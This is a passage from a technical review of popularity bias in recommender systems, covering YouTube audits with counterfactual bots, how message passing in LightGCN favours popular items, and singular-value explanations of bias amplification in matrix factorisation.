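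The same experiments support the other half of the assumption, that recommendations do not change preferences, at least in the short run. The slanted recommendations had almost no detectable effect on attitudes. The two exceptions, both in one experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of months or years of exposure, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects on small, susceptible groups.

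The weakest of the three assumptions is that neighbour-based filtering resembles real platforms. The simulated graph contains a tenth of all possible links, while the Gowalla graph contains fewer than one in a thousand. In the simulation, no item is better than another in the same topic, and a user is equally likely to notice all 20 recommendations. The model also has no subscriptions. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treat these as a way around the recommender, but on YouTube they influence what it recommends. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel received 53% of all recommendations for such channels.

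Some evidence suggests that other kinds of collaborative filtering can also deamplify content. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how many recommended items carry content warnings, such as those for gore, with how many items in each user's history do. On both of its datasets, a matrix factorisation method amplified items with warnings least and, on average, recommended fewer of them than users had chosen before. Items with warnings were amplified most by recommending the most popular items on one dataset and by recommending at random on the other. These results cover only the recommended lists, so they do not show what users would have chosen from them.

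Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one set of parameters. They defend this by comparing their model to an "existence proof", since it shows that a simple model with reasonable settings can produce both findings at once. This is a fair defence of the claim that niche appeal could explain the paradox, but it does not show that niche appeal is the explanation on YouTube, or how often the result would hold under different settings.

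### Bots that copy real users

Testing the explanation on YouTube itself requires comparing what a person watches with what the same person would watch if they only followed recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) approximates this comparison. Horta Ribeiro and West, two of the three researchers behind the 2023 simulation, also worked on the study.

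The researchers selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right content and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist content. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation beside the video, one took a random recommendation from beside the video, and one took a random recommendation from the homepage. With repetitions, this gave 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

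All three kinds of rule-following bot watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist histories and largest for the people who watched the most far-right content. It was also larger for homepage recommendations than for those beside the video. The difference stayed about the same over the 60 videos, whereas extreme recommendations rose steadily in the first simulation. Results were similar for far-left histories, and for far-right bots that also subscribed to the person's three most-watched channels.

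In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right recommendations beside the video disappeared within 30 to 40 videos, however long the earlier history was. On the homepage, a few remained after 90 videos, and they faded more slowly when the far-right history was longer.

These results support the conclusion that YouTube's recommendations do not drive the consumption of extreme videos, but they also weaken the premise that the recommender favours such videos. If bots that follow recommendations watch milder content than the people they imitate, the recommender does not seem to favour extreme content relative to what those people choose. The audits instead compared later recommendations with earlier ones. A recommender can raise the share of problematic channels from 1.2% to 2.5% for a typical bot and still show far-right enthusiasts less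 extreme content than they would otherwise watch.

The study supports the 2023 explanation less directly. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the videos by popularity instead of politics, they found no consistent effect, so the data do not show that YouTube moderated partisan viewing by steering people towards more popular videos. The baseline is also imperfect. The real people had chosen some of their videos from recommendations, so it does not show what they would have watched without a recommender.

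The bots also watched several months of videos in two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. All the data are from after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender and said that the change had sharply reduced viewing of "borderline" content. The results therefore can't show whether earlier claims about radicalisation were right at the time.

Newer audits have only partly followed the advice to model what users want. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) studied YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. In more than 12,000 sessions, bots with no viewing history opened the national news section and let autoplay choose the next four videos. This shows what a passive newcomer would see. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* comes closer to measuring demand. It compares the Republican skew in its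 bots' feeds with the skew that would arise if engagement measures such as views, likes and comments alone determined recommendations. Engagement is still an imperfect measure of demand, because videos that TikTok has already promoted have had more chances to collect views and likes.

### Exposure and consumption in graph recommenders

The neighbour-based recommender in the 2023 simulation is a graph method, and the distinction between exposure and consumption applies to graph recommenders generally. Studies of LightGCN and similar models usually record which items appear in the top 20 recommendations, so they measure exposure.

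If users choose in proportion to utility, as in the second simulation, a simple formula relates the two:

share of choices = s · q / (s · q + 1 − s)

Here s is the share of slots that a type of item receives, and q is how much the user values an item of that type relative to other items. Suppose niche items fill 15% of the slots. A user who values them a tenth as much as other items will choose them about 2% of the time, while a user who values them ten times as much will choose them about 64% of the time. Doubling the niche items' share of slots to 30% raises the first user's figure only to about 4%.

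A fairness method that gives obscure creators more slots may therefore bring them few extra listeners or buyers if it shows their work to people who don't want it. Tsintzou and colleagues' simulated users similarly rarely accepted the items that re-ranking had added to their lists. But while users can ignore an item they don't want, they cannot pick one that the list leaves out. When a graph model gives nearly all its slots to popular items, people with unusual tastes lose options they would have used. This is why the Far Right enthusiasts in the simulation consumed less than their baseline.

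The simulation measured only how a recommender with fixed data treats newcomers, not what happens when a system retrains on the resulting choices. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that the observed effect of retraining can depend on whether one compares different levels of reliance on recommendations or follows one level over time.

Some later work has credited the 2023 paper with more than it tested. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (Navarro, Buciulea and colleagues, 2025) cites it and another paper for the finding that biased links or biased data about nodes can amplify harmful biases in later tasks. The 2023 paper's simulation had no demographic groups and did not compare biased graphs with unbiased ones. When its simulated users chose by preference, the recommender deamplified the extreme topics. Evidence that graph structure itself adds to popularity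 bias or group disparities has to come from other studies.

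## How message passing gives popular items more influence

Any recommender that learns from past choices has more training examples for popular items. With message passing, learning from one link also changes the embeddings of users and items several links away. In a 2023 paper on graph convolutions, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the YouTube browsing study) conclude that this benefits popular items, and that each added layer increases their advantage.

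### Influence as a gradient

Training changes a model's embeddings in small steps to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives low scores to items that users chose. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the embedding the opposite way. A longer gradient produces a bigger move.

For a link between user u and item i, Chen and colleagues use this loss:

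loss(u, i) = −ln σ(e(u) · e(i)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here, the influence of node i on node k means the gradient, with respect to k's embedding, of the total loss over all of i's links. In matrix factorisation, each user who chose an item appears in only one term of that item's loss. An item with 400 links therefore influences more users than an item with 25, but its influence on each user is about the same. With message passing, the item's final embedding is a weighted sum of other embeddings, so its loss also affects the embeddings of users who never chose it.

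For an item with d links, the strength of the pull comes from two factors:

1. The item's total loss has d terms, one for each link. This gives a factor of d.
2. Every term contains the item's final embedding, which adds up messages from d neighbours. Each message's weight includes 1/√d, so this gives a factor of d · 1/√d = √d.

Multiplying them gives d^(3/2), so

influence of i on k ≈ −c · d(i)^(3/2) · p(i)

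where c is a positive constant and p(i), the path term, is the average contribution of the paths from one of i's neighbours to k. An item with 400 links has 16 times as many as an item with 25. If their path terms are equal, its influence is 16^(3/2) = 64 times as large.

The second factor depends on many paths connecting the item and the user. With one layer, only one path leads from an item to each user who chose it, so the second factor is 1/√d and influence grows as √d. The item with 400 links then has just 4 times the influence. With three layers, the item also reaches the same user through its other users, and the exponent of d can rise towards 3/2.

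### From influence to wider score gaps

Suppose a popular item r and a less popular item s both influence user t. Under the assumptions listed below, one training step moves the user's embedding towards both items:

new e(t) = e(t) + c · [d(r)^(3/2) · ê(r) + d(s)^(3/2) · ê(s)]

Here ê is an item's embedding scaled to length 1, and c now includes the length of the path terms. If e(r) has length a, e(s) has length b, and the angle between them is θ, the user's score for r minus the score for s changes by

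c · [d(r)^(3/2) · (a − b cos θ) − d(s)^(3/2) · (b − a cos θ)]

If e(r) is at least as long as e(s), then a − b cos θ is at least as large as b − a cos θ. Since r also has the higher degree, the change favours r. With equal lengths and the earlier degrees of 400 and 25, the first term is 64 times the second.

The next round of averaging can widen the gap again, because each item's embedding takes in part of the user's new embedding. This happens only if the user has at least as much weight in the popular item's average as in the other item's.

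The argument rests on four assumptions, and Chen and colleagues tested only some of them:

| Assumption | What Chen and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Path terms have the same length for all nodes | Measured them in LightGCN for nodes two links apart, and found little change with degree |
| An item's path term points the same way as its embedding | Assumed it |
| Popular nodes have longer embeddings | Took it from earlier work |
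| Popular items give a user at least as much weight in averaging | Measured the average weight, which generally rose with item degree |

Both measurements leave gaps. In a user-item graph, the nodes two links from an item are other items, so the first measurement does not directly cover an item's influence on users. The last assumption has a more serious problem, because when a user chose both a popular item and a less popular one, LightGCN gives the popular item's link the smaller weight, the opposite of what the argument requires. The popular item can have the larger weight only in the total over all paths, after several layers.

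The assumption about direction is plausible because the path term averages the embeddings of an item's users, and training moves each user's embedding towards those of the items they chose. The assumption about length matters less because the gap also widens when the two embeddings are equally long.

The analysis makes two further simplifications, with opposite effects. First, it leaves out a factor of 1 − σ(score) in the pull from each link. This factor shrinks as the score rises, so a popular item that already scores highly pulls less than the formula implies. Second, it leaves out negative examples, the pairs of users and unchosen items that training pushes apart. *Investigating Accuracy-Novelty Performance for Graph-based Collaborative Filtering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that if a system draws these items uniformly from the catalogue, they are less popular on average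 than the items in positive examples. Including them would therefore add to the popular items' advantage.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report a similar outcome in *Mitigating the Popularity Bias in Graph-based Collaborative Filtering*, where a few popular items dominate the embedding space and users' embeddings cluster around them. *How Does Topology Bias Distort Message Passing in Graph Recommender?* (2025) uses a different kind of analysis and concludes that message passing consistently benefits highly connected nodes.

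### Adding layers on Gowalla

Chen and colleagues trained LightGCN on the Gowalla check-in data with different numbers of layers. As they added layers, recall gradually rose, while the share of long-tail items in the top 20 recommendations fell markedly. They chart the fall without giving exact figures. The long-tail share also fell on Yelp2018, a dataset of business reviews, and on Amazon-Book.

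The three-layer model's recall on Gowalla was 18.2% for all held-out choices but only 4.3% for held-out choices of long-tail items. On Yelp2018, the figures were 6.3% and 0.9%.

Extra layers improve accuracy only slightly. In the original LightGCN tests on Gowalla, He and colleagues measured a recall of 0.1755 with one layer, 0.1777 with two, 0.1823 with three and 0.1830 with four, a total gain of about 4%. Some of this gain may come from the shift towards popular items. The held-out choices are a random sample of the same skewed data, so a model can improve its recall by recommending popular items more often.

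The experiment's results fit the gradient analysis but do not test it directly. The analysis is based on only the last layer's embedding and one link at a time, whereas LightGCN averages all the layers and, in this experiment, used a loss that compared each chosen item with an unchosen one. More layers also mean more averaging, which favours popular items even without training.

### The limit of many layers

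To see why, suppose that every node's embedding is one shared vector s multiplied by the square root of the node's degree. LightGCN's update for user u then gives

sum over the items i that u chose of √d(i) · s / √(d(u) · d(i)) = d(u) · s / √d(u) = √d(u) · s

The result is the embedding that the user started with. The same holds for items, so this pattern survives any number of layers.

On a connected graph, where a path joins every pair of nodes, all but one of the other patterns shrink with each layer. The exception gives users and items opposite signs, which flip at every layer. LightGCN averages over layers, which cancels this pattern out as the number of layers grows. Zhao and colleagues remove it by also linking every node to itself, and reach essentially the same limit.

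Every final embedding therefore approaches √d times the same vector, and the scores approach

score(u, i) = √(d(u) · d(i)) · |s|²

For any one user, only d(i) differs between items, so every user's ranking approaches a ranking by popularity unless s is zero. In the small graph from the first section, X, A and B have 4, 2 and 1 links, so every user's scores for them approach the ratio 2 : 1.41 : 1.

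Adding layers can reverse which item contributes more to a user's embedding. In that graph, user 4 chose X and B. After one layer, user 4's embedding contains twice as much of B as of X, because the formula gives more weight to less popular items. In the limit of many layers, it contains twice as much of X as of B.

Models with two to four layers do not come close to this limit. For example, a difference in taste between two groups of users with few links between them might shrink by 10% per layer. After three layers, 73% of it would remain, and LightGCN's average, which includes the starting embeddings, would keep 86%. Even with 32 layers, the average would keep 29%, although only 3% would remain in the last layer.

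Training also works against the limit, because it adjusts the starting embeddings to rank each user's own choices highly, which a single popularity ranking does poorly. Averaging over layers helps too. In He et al.'s experiments, accuracy usually peaked at two layers and was worst at four when they used only the last layer, but with the average, four layers did about as well as three. Chen et al. treat the clustering of embeddings in shallow models as a separate problem from over-smoothing in very deep ones.

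Zhao and colleagues trained LightGCN with up to 32 layers. The table shows the typical popularity of the items in users' top 20, measured as the geometric mean of the items' degrees and calculated from their novelty scores. The number in brackets is the average rank correlation between an item's popularity and its position in the list, where 1 means the list is ordered exactly by popularity.

| Layers | Amazon-Movie | Amazon-Book | Yelp2018 |
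|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 links (0.18) | 84 links (0.18) | 125 links (0.25) |
| 4 | 95 links (0.19) | 86 links (0.20) | 122 links (0.25) |
| 8 | 98 links (0.22) | 98 links (0.25) | 148 links (0.34) |
| 16 | 129 links (0.31) | 128 links (0.33) | 156 links (0.36) |
| 32 | 178 links (0.39) | 186 links (0.42) | 165 links (0.39) |

Very deep models clearly favour popular items, but even at 32 layers the correlation is only about 0.4. Between two and four layers, typical popularity hardly changed, and on two of the datasets it fell slightly. This fits poorly with the results of Chen and colleagues, who also tested on Yelp2018 and Amazon-Book and report a marked fall in long-tail share. The measures differ, since long-tail share depends only on whether each item is among the most popular 20%. Still, the contrast suggests that depth has only a modest effect in models of normal size, or that its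 effect depends on the details of the test.

### Why dividing by degree is not enough

LightGCN's division by degree only partly offsets the effect of an item's popularity. An item of degree d sends d messages, each weakened by a factor of √d, so their total still grows as √d.

Zhao and colleagues study a general version of the formula, in which each message has the weight

1 / (d(receiver)^r · d(sender)^(1−r))

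LightGCN sets r to 1/2. In the many-layer limit, embeddings grow as degree to the power 1 − r. They are proportional to degree if r is 0 and independent of it if r is 1, when each node takes a plain average of its neighbours. With r at 1, every node ends up with the same embedding, so all items tie. The model then no longer ranks items by popularity, but it also no longer reflects users' individual tastes.

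Trained models of normal depth show the same tendency. On Amazon-Book, the typical recommended item had 125 links with r = 0, 89 with LightGCN's square roots and 76 with r = 1. He et al. had also tried r = 1 but kept the square roots because they were more accurate overall. On Gowalla, for example, recall was 0.183 with the square roots and 0.172 with r = 1.

Popular items can also have an advantage in the direction of their embeddings, which a correction for length would miss. In their May 2026 paper on debiasing message passing, Islam and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, which ignores length, between the LightGCN embeddings of users and the items they had chosen. Similarity was generally higher for more popular items in two of the three datasets, Coat (coat shopping) and Yahoo! R3 (songs). In the third, KuaiRec (short videos), the least popular half of the videos had higher similarity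 than the next quarter but accounted for only 2.4% of the links. These results are consistent with user embeddings moving towards those of popular items, but they do not show how much of the movement comes from message passing, because the paper did not compare LightGCN with matrix factorisation.

### The disagreement over depth

Islam and colleagues put more emphasis on deeper layers, although an obvious response would be to rely on them less if those layers favour popular items. They multiply the messages that leave layer l by (l + 1)^η, so a higher η increases this emphasis. With η = 3 and four layers, the multipliers are 1, 8, 27 and 64 before any rescaling.

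Islam and colleagues argue that the first layer reflects only a user's direct choices, which past exposure has shaped, while deeper layers bring in a wider range of items, including obscure ones that the user might like. They acknowledge that deeper layers can carry popularity too. Another paper with the same lead author, *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, is closer to Chen and colleagues' view. In it, Islam, Zheleva and Wang (2026) write that repeated propagation makes popular items even more dominant.

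LightGCN's formula shows how both sides can be partly right. In any layer that carries items' starting embeddings to users, if the weight each user u receives from item i is multiplied by √d(u), the results add up to √d(i) over all users. This total is the same however deep the layer is, so depth changes only which users receive the weight.

At the first layer, an item's influence goes only to users who already have the item, and the system will not recommend it to them. At deeper layers, the influence spreads to other users. Obscure items therefore reach more people, as Islam and colleagues argue. But popular items also spread, with a larger total weight, and a short recommendation list keeps only the items with the highest scores.

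Islam and colleagues also prove that a higher η gives deeper layers a larger role in the gradient. This follows almost directly from how they define the weights. It doesn't show that deeper layers favour popular items less, which is the point in dispute.

The paper's experiments also leave the question open. Accuracy was highest with η set to 3 on KuaiRec, the most skewed dataset and the one where the model had four layers. The best value was 2 on Coat and 0 on Yahoo! R3, the sparsest dataset, where extra emphasis on deeper layers did not help. The paper does not report how the long-tail share changed. On KuaiRec, nearly all of the full method's gain over LightGCN came from popular videos. Recall rose from 0.004 to 0.036 for these but only from 0 to 0.0002 for niche ones.

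The full method also reduces the weight of links that seem to reflect popularity, normally at the first layer only. On the most skewed artificial dataset, removing either the layer weights or the link correction alone lowered recall from 0.078 to 0.062. No variant removed both, so emphasis on deeper layers may help only when those layers spread embeddings that the method has already corrected.

A direct test would keep LightGCN at four layers, leave out the link correction, and vary η, including negative values that emphasise the early layers. It would use datasets with different amounts of skew, with test data from users who were shown items at random, so that past exposure did not favour popular items. For each setting, it would report long-tail items' share of the top 20 and their recall. Applying the same layer weights to trained embeddings, without retraining, would separate the effect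 of averaging from that of the gradients.

If the long-tail share fell as η rose, Chen and colleagues would be right that depth reduces exposure for obscure items. If the share fell but recall for those items rose, deeper layers would lead to fewer recommendations of obscure items but better matches between those items and users. Only a rise in both share and recall would support giving deeper layers more weight to help the long tail.

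## How much of the amplification comes from the graph

Matrix factorisation doesn't average embeddings over neighbours, yet it can favour popular items as heavily as graph-based models do. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a matrix factorisation model on 7.2 million links between 47,890 users and 26,047 items from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of users' choices but filled over 99.7% of the recommendation slots. The top 0.6%, about 156 items, filled more than 63%.

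On this dataset, the popular items' share rose from 86.3% of choices to 99.7% of recommendation slots, a relative increase of only 16%. The share of the other 80% of the catalogue fell from 13.7% to less than 0.3%, a loss of about 98%, so message passing could hardly have reduced the long tail's exposure further.

### Splitting the scores into patterns

Lin and colleagues explain this by looking at the full table of scores that a trained model predicts, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, each with one number per user, one number per item and an overall strength:

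score(u, i) = σ1 · p1(u) · q1(i) + σ2 · p2(u) · q2(i) + …

The strengths σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … are the table's singular values, and the lists of numbers p and q are its singular vectors. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, and lists from different patterns are perpendicular, so no pattern repeats part of another. The leading pattern is the closest approximation in squared error to the table that uses only one number per user and one per item.

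In the small graph from the first section, users 1 to 4 all chose X, users 2 and 3 also chose A, and user 4 also chose B. A matrix factorisation model with one-number embeddings that minimises the squared error over the whole table learns the leading pattern in these choices. The item embeddings are 0.85 for X, 0.50 for A and 0.19 for B, and the user embeddings are 0.85, 1.34, 1.34 and 1.04. User 1's score for A is then 0.85 × 0.50, or about 0.42.

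All the user embeddings are positive, so every user gets the same ranking of X, A, B, which is the order of popularity. Even user 4, who chose B and not A, gets a higher score for A. Embeddings of two numbers leave room for the next pattern, which sets A against B:

| | A, one number | B, one number | A, two numbers | B, two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| User 4 | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.87 |

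The larger model gets user 4's choice right and switches user 1's recommendation from A to B, the less popular item. The one-number model had recommended A to user 1 only because it couldn't represent anything except the leading pattern.

### Popularity in the leading pattern

In the small graph, the items' values in the leading pattern are in the ratio 1 : 0.59 : 0.23, and their popularities are in the ratio 1 : 0.50 : 0.25. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.997.

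Lin and colleagues found almost the same alignment in real data. They trained matrix factorisation, LightGCN and another graph model, XSimGCL, with three different loss functions on MovieLens, Douban and the Brazilian news site Globo. The cosine similarity between the items' popularity and the leading item vector was mostly about 0.99 and always above 0.98. It was about as high for matrix factorisation, which doesn't use message passing, as for the two graph models, which do.

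Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest numbers in the lists, so these values are weak evidence about individual long-tail items. In the small graph, A's number is 18% too high relative to X's, but the similarity is still 0.997.

Alignment alone is also not amplification. If a model reproduced every pattern in the data at its original strength, its scores would match users' past choices exactly. The scores become more skewed than the data when the leading pattern is too strong relative to the others. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why this happens.

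One source of amplification is the size of the embeddings. A model whose embeddings have d numbers can hold at most d patterns, unless it transforms the inner products afterwards. Designers keep embeddings small to save memory and avoid fitting noise. When Lin and colleagues trained matrix factorisation on MovieLens with smaller and smaller embeddings, the leading pattern's share of the total squared strength rose, and so did popular items' share of the recommendations.

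The other reason is that training learns strong patterns first. For matrix factorisation trained in infinitesimally small steps, earlier work gives the strength of pattern k at time t as

σk(t) = s · exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/σk(0))

where s is the strength that the pattern eventually reaches. Suppose two patterns start at 0.01 and eventually reach 4 and 1. At t = 1.5, the stronger pattern has reached 3.99, but the weaker one has reached only 0.17. A model that stops training then has a ratio of 24 to 1 where the finished model would have 4 to 1.

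In the MovieLens experiment, popular items also dominated the recommendations most at the start of training and less as it went on, but many of the weaker patterns were still growing when training ended. Training for much longer would have reduced the bias, but it would have required more computation and increased the risk of overfitting.

Message passing has an effect in the same direction as small embeddings and short training. Each round of averaging preserves a pattern based on node degree and shrinks nearly all the others, as the limit of many layers shows.

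### What the theorems guarantee

Lin and colleagues also try to prove that the alignment must occur. Their first theorem assumes that popularity follows a power law, meaning that the g-th most popular item has a popularity proportional to 1/g^α. It also assumes that the model has enough capacity and minimises squared error over the whole table, so that its leading pattern matches the one in the data. If r is the list of item popularities and r_max is the largest of them, then

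cos(r, q1) ≥ σ1² / (r_max · √ζ(2α)) · √(1 − r_max · (ζ(α) − 1) / σ1²)

where ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + … For α above 2, this implies a simpler bound:

cos(r, q1) ≥ √((2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α))

The guaranteed similarity gets closer to 1 as the fall in popularity gets steeper. It is 0.57 for α just above 2, 0.89 for α = 3 and 0.99 for α = 6.

Popularity falls off far less steeply in real catalogues. With α above 2, the most popular item would receive more than 60% of all choices. The most popular film on MovieLens receives about 0.5%, according to the paper's figures.

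The longer formula also fails on these data. For MovieLens, the paper reports a σ1² of about 560,000 and an r_max of about 4,600. With α = 1.5, the formula gives a lower bound of 110 for the cosine, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The popularity of these films therefore does not follow such a power law.

On Douban and Globo, the assumption about training fails too. In a table of 0s and 1s, where each 1 is a link, σ1² cannot exceed the number of 1s, and the best approximation of the table has the same σ1². But the trained model's reported σ1² is about 12 million on Douban, which has 7.2 million links, and 8.3 million on Globo, which has 2.0 million. The alignment that Lin and colleagues measured is still good evidence, but the theorem does not explain the alignment.

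Their second theorem concerns η, the share of users whose top recommendation is the single most popular item. It assumes the same power law and a nearly perfect alignment:

η ≥ (1/n) · φ( √(2ζ(2α)) / (1 − 2^(−α)) · ((σ1 + σ2 + …)/σ1 − 1) )

Here n is the number of users, and φ(a) is the number of users whose p1(u) is larger than a. When the leading singular value grows relative to the rest, the value inside φ falls, more users have a p1(u) above it, and the guaranteed share rises.

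This guarantee is also weak in practice. The squares of all the p1(u) add up to 1, so in a large population few users can exceed any sizeable threshold. With the 6,022 users in the MovieLens data, the theorem can guarantee the most popular film the top spot for 10% of users only if the sum of all the other singular values is less than about 3% of the leading one. The theorem supports the claim that a stronger leading pattern favours popular items, but it gives little indication of the size of the effect.

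### Beyond power laws

Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, removes the power-law assumption but keeps the assumption that the model finds the best approximation in squared error. For any distribution of popularity,

cos(r, q1) ≥ σ1² / √(sum of r(i)²) · √(1 − (total links − r_max) / σ1²)

The theorem as printed omits the square root over the sum of squares, but the proof includes it. In the small graph, σ1² is 5.40, the squared popularities add up to 21, and the items other than X have three links in total. The theorem therefore guarantees a similarity of at least 0.79, and the actual value is 0.997.

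The formula gives no guarantee if σ1² is smaller than the number of links to all items except the most popular. This is true of MovieLens, where σ1² is about 560,000 and the other films together have about 990,000 links.

Lyubinin also asks how much of the popularity list the first k patterns capture together. The answer depends on μ, the sum of the squared popularities divided by the number of users. This equals the total popularity of the items that an average user chose. If μ is larger than σ(k+1)², the squared cosine between the popularity list and its closest match within the first k patterns is at least

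(σ1² / μ) · (μ − σ(k+1)²) / (σ1² − σ(k+1)²)

If μ is smaller, this result guarantees nothing. In the small graph, μ is 5.25 and σ2² is 1.32, so the similarity with the leading pattern alone must be at least 0.995. This bound is much closer to the actual value than the other one.

The alignment can fail when a platform has separate audiences. For example, a platform might consist of two copies of the small graph, one for each of two languages, with no items in common and slightly more activity in one copy. The leading pattern then describes only the more active community, while the popularity list covers both, so the list's similarity to the pattern is only about 0.7. The bound for one pattern correctly drops to zero, because σ2², now about 5.40, exceeds μ. The first two patterns together still capture almost all of the popularity list.

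Lyubinin also proves upper limits on the alignment, which confirm that it need not be close to 1 for every dataset. One of these limits is uninformative when the smallest singular value is zero, which is common. The figure of 0.99 was observed in three datasets and may not hold for others. For example, a platform with several separate audiences may have popularity spread over several patterns.

### Early comparisons of graph models with other recommenders

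If compression already favours popular items, message passing accounts only for the bias that a graph model adds over a comparable model without message passing. The models in published comparisons often differ in other ways too.

In 2022, Chizari and colleagues tested seven recommenders on 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens and on listening records from the music site LastFM. DMF and NeuMF are neural versions of matrix factorisation. ItemKNN recommends items similar to those the user already chose, and NNCF is a neural network that also uses information about neighbouring users and items. The three graph neural networks were LightGCN, its predecessor NGCF, and SGL, which also trains each node to keep a similar embedding when parts of the graph are randomly removed. The table gives the results for lists of ten items, where average popularity is the mean number of links per recommended item.

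| Model | MovieLens: recall | Gini index | Average popularity | LastFM: recall | Gini index | Average popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMF | 0.21 | 0.93 | 252 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 342 |
| NeuMF | 0.23 | 0.89 | 212 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 157 |
| ItemKNN | 0.22 | 0.93 | 250 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 132 |
| NNCF | 0.24 | 0.91 | 218 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 185 |
| NGCF | 0.25 | 0.93 | 255 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 155 |
| LightGCN | 0.18 | 0.97 | 312 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 148 |
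| SGL | 0.25 | 0.89 | 209 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 114 |

On MovieLens, LightGCN recommended the most popular films and spread its recommendations least evenly. It showed only 7% of the catalogue, compared with 31% for SGL and 36% for NeuMF. On LastFM, LightGCN recommended less popular artists than three of the four non-graph models did. SGL's recommendations had the lowest average popularity on both datasets, except for MovieLens lists of 5 and 15, where NeuMF's was slightly lower.

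Chizari and colleagues conclude that graph neural networks are more accurate but generally more prone to amplifying bias, with SGL as the exception. The table only partly supports this. LightGCN's ranking changes completely between datasets, and the spread within each group of models is larger than any consistent difference between the groups. They also describe SGL's lower Gini index as a sign of less diversity, but by their own formula a lower index means more equal exposure.

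LightGCN was also the least accurate model on MovieLens, which is unusual. Poor tuning or too little training could explain both its low accuracy and its tendency to recommend popular films, since the leading pattern dominates early in training. The study has no plain matrix factorisation model to isolate the effect of message passing, and ItemKNN, classed in the study as a non-graph method, also relies on paths between users and items. The study also doesn't compare the recommendations with the popularity of users' past choices, so it can't show how much any of the seven models amplified the skew in the data.

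The results for gender were different. Chizari and colleagues used a measure called differential fairness, which compares how likely a model is to give the same predicted score to men and to women:

exp(−ε) ≤ P(score | men) / P(score | women) ≤ exp(ε)

An ε of 0 means that the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and an ε of 0.69 means that a score can be up to twice as likely for one group as for the other. On MovieLens, all three graph models had lower values than the other four models. On LastFM, the values were closer together, except for DMF's, which was high. SGL had the lowest value on both datasets.

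A model can therefore recommend more popular items and still score items more similarly for men and women, possibly because scores dominated by popularity differ less from user to user. However, similar scores do not mean that the recommendations are equally good for both groups, and the measure does not evaluate the final lists.

### Accuracy, exposure and activity groups on Amazon

In 2023, Anelli and colleagues set out to compare eight graph models with four classical ones on Amazon purchases, but their published comparison covers only four graph models and two classical ones. The graph models are LightGCN, DGCF, LR-GCCF and GFCF, which uses the fixed formula from Shen and colleagues instead of learned embeddings. The classical ones are BPRMF, a matrix factorisation model, and RP3β. They tried 48 settings for each model and kept the most accurate.

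On all three datasets (baby products, children's clothing and men's clothing), the graph models were more accurate, and the classical models gave long-tail items a much larger share of the slots. To assess user fairness, Anelli and colleagues divided users into four groups by how many items they had chosen and measured how much the predicted ratings varied between the groups. Neither kind of model was consistently fairer by this measure.

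RP3β, one of the two methods that did best on exposure, is a random walk on the user-item graph with a correction for popularity, so this is not a comparison between methods that use the graph and methods that don't. The comparison with BPRMF is more relevant to message passing, but the published charts rescale every measure so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which can make a small difference look as large as a big one.

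The data were also unusually sparse. Anelli and colleagues sampled 60,000 interactions from each dataset and then removed users and items with few links. This left the men's clothing data with 27,656 items and 51,519 links. That is fewer than two links per item, compared with 25 in the Gowalla data. With so few links, the random sample determines which items look popular.

In a more detailed analysis of all eight graph models on the men's clothing data, results varied widely. GAT-CF, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had the highest long-tail share, at 38%. Among the models that skip explicit message passing, such as GFCF, the highest was 18%. GAT-CF's accuracy was poor, while LR-GCCF, a simplified graph network similar to LightGCN, came closest to combining high accuracy with long-tail exposure.

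Anelli and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varied between the activity groups for these eight models. GFCF was accurate and fairly consistent across the groups, but UltraGCN and DGCF could look fair or unfair depending on their settings. A fair result for one configuration is therefore weak evidence that the type of model is fair.

The same analysis seems to contradict the finding by Chen and colleagues that extra layers reduce the long-tail share. When models explored user-to-user and item-to-item links over two hops instead of one, the highest long-tail share rose from 34% to 38%, and exposure also became more equal. But each figure is the best result from any model with any setting. The best model for accuracy was not the best for exposure, and for some measures the best model at one hop differed from the best at two. Testing the effect of depth would require adding layers to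 the same model and changing nothing else.

### Newer comparisons and the role of tuning

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the experiments with political videos, made a better-controlled comparison in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*. They trained matrix factorisation and several newer models in the same software, with 64-number embeddings. They tuned each model's settings and trained it until its accuracy on validation data stopped improving. They measured the average popularity of the top ten recommendations on a dataset of 58,059 items from Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

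Matrix factorisation averaged 1,473 links and LightGCN averaged 1,643, which is 12% more. DGCF averaged 6% more than matrix factorisation, while NCL, a graph model with an extra training objective that brings related users and items closer together, averaged 15% less. All three graph models were more accurate than matrix factorisation.

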